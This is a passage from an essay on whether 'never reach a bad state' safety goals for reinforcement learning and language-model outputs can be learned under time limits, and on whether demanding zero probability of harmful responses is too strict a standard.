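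They proved that this is possible for exactly the specifications that can be settled within a bounded number of steps. "Never reach a bad state" has no time limit, so it is not learnable in this sense.

Suppose a worker must choose one of two machines and use it forever. One is harmless, and the other explodes with probability p each time it is used. If she picks the harmless machine, she is safe with probability one. If she picks the other, it will almost surely explode eventually. She may first test each machine n times, but however large n is, p could be as small as 1/(100n). In that case, there is at least a 99 percent chance that she sees no explosion during testing and has to guess.

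A time limit removes the problem. If she will use the machine only 1,000 times and accepts an error of 1 percent, she can ignore any p below 1 in 100,000, because either machine is then good enough.

Later papers give conditions under which learning without a time limit is possible. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives an algorithm that needs one extra input, the ε-recurrence time, which describes how quickly a policy achieves its objective. In the example, an upper bound on this time would rule out explosions that are possible but extremely rare. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that an objective is learnable if it is computably continuous. Roughly, this means that a program can estimate how well any run does, to any desired accuracy, from a long enough initial part of the run. According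 to the paper, several earlier methods replace an LTL specification with a substitute that matches it only in a limit that no program reaches.

A response with a maximum length has a time limit, so these results do not rule out learning to write safely. But the number of samples needed can grow with the number of states. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁷⁷ texts of 128 tokens, so a practical method has to assume that similar texts have similar costs. PAC learning also guarantees only a nearly optimal policy, which may still fail with a small positive probability.

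### Is the standard too strict?

Almost-sure safety can be criticised as too strict, because a single harmful text with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ violates it. A service that wrote a trillion responses a day for a billion years would produce that text about 10⁻⁵⁷ times on average. Yet the standard treats a model that could produce it as unsafe, just like a model that causes harm in every second response. Sootla and colleagues themselves say that the criterion can be too restrictive for some applications.

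The objection is correct if 10⁻⁸⁰ is the total probability of all harmful texts, but misleading if it is the probability of just one, because ordinary responses are also that improbable. A text of 266 tokens, each chosen with probability 1/2, has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰. If a model could express the same harmful content in 10⁷⁸ ways, each with this probability, that content would appear in 1 percent of its responses.

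Defenders of the strict standard reply that small risks add up, as they do for an agent that samples a fatal action once in a thousand steps. How much force this has depends on the size of the risk:

| Probability of a harmful response | Expected number in a billion responses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 10⁻⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁷¹ |

The reply is convincing for the first two rows but irrelevant to the last. The last row also applies to a single user who keeps submitting the same prompt, and Larsen suggests that attackers could exploit borderline prompts this way. The risk therefore has to be small for each prompt someone might choose, not just on average.

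A small positive limit on the probability of harm suits most purposes better than a limit of zero. An operator who expects a billion responses and accepts a 1 percent chance that at least one is harmful needs a probability of at most about 10⁻¹¹ per response. Establishing this by testing alone would require about 300 billion responses without a failure and a judge that never makes a mistake.

The best practical argument for requiring a risk of exactly zero, where a designer can enforce it, is that nobody then has to estimate a probability. If a language model controls a computer and must never delete a certain file, the designer can withhold permission to delete it. The risk from that action is then zero whatever the temperature, the batch size or the network's weights. A designer can't rule out harmful advice this way, because no program can list all the texts that contain it.
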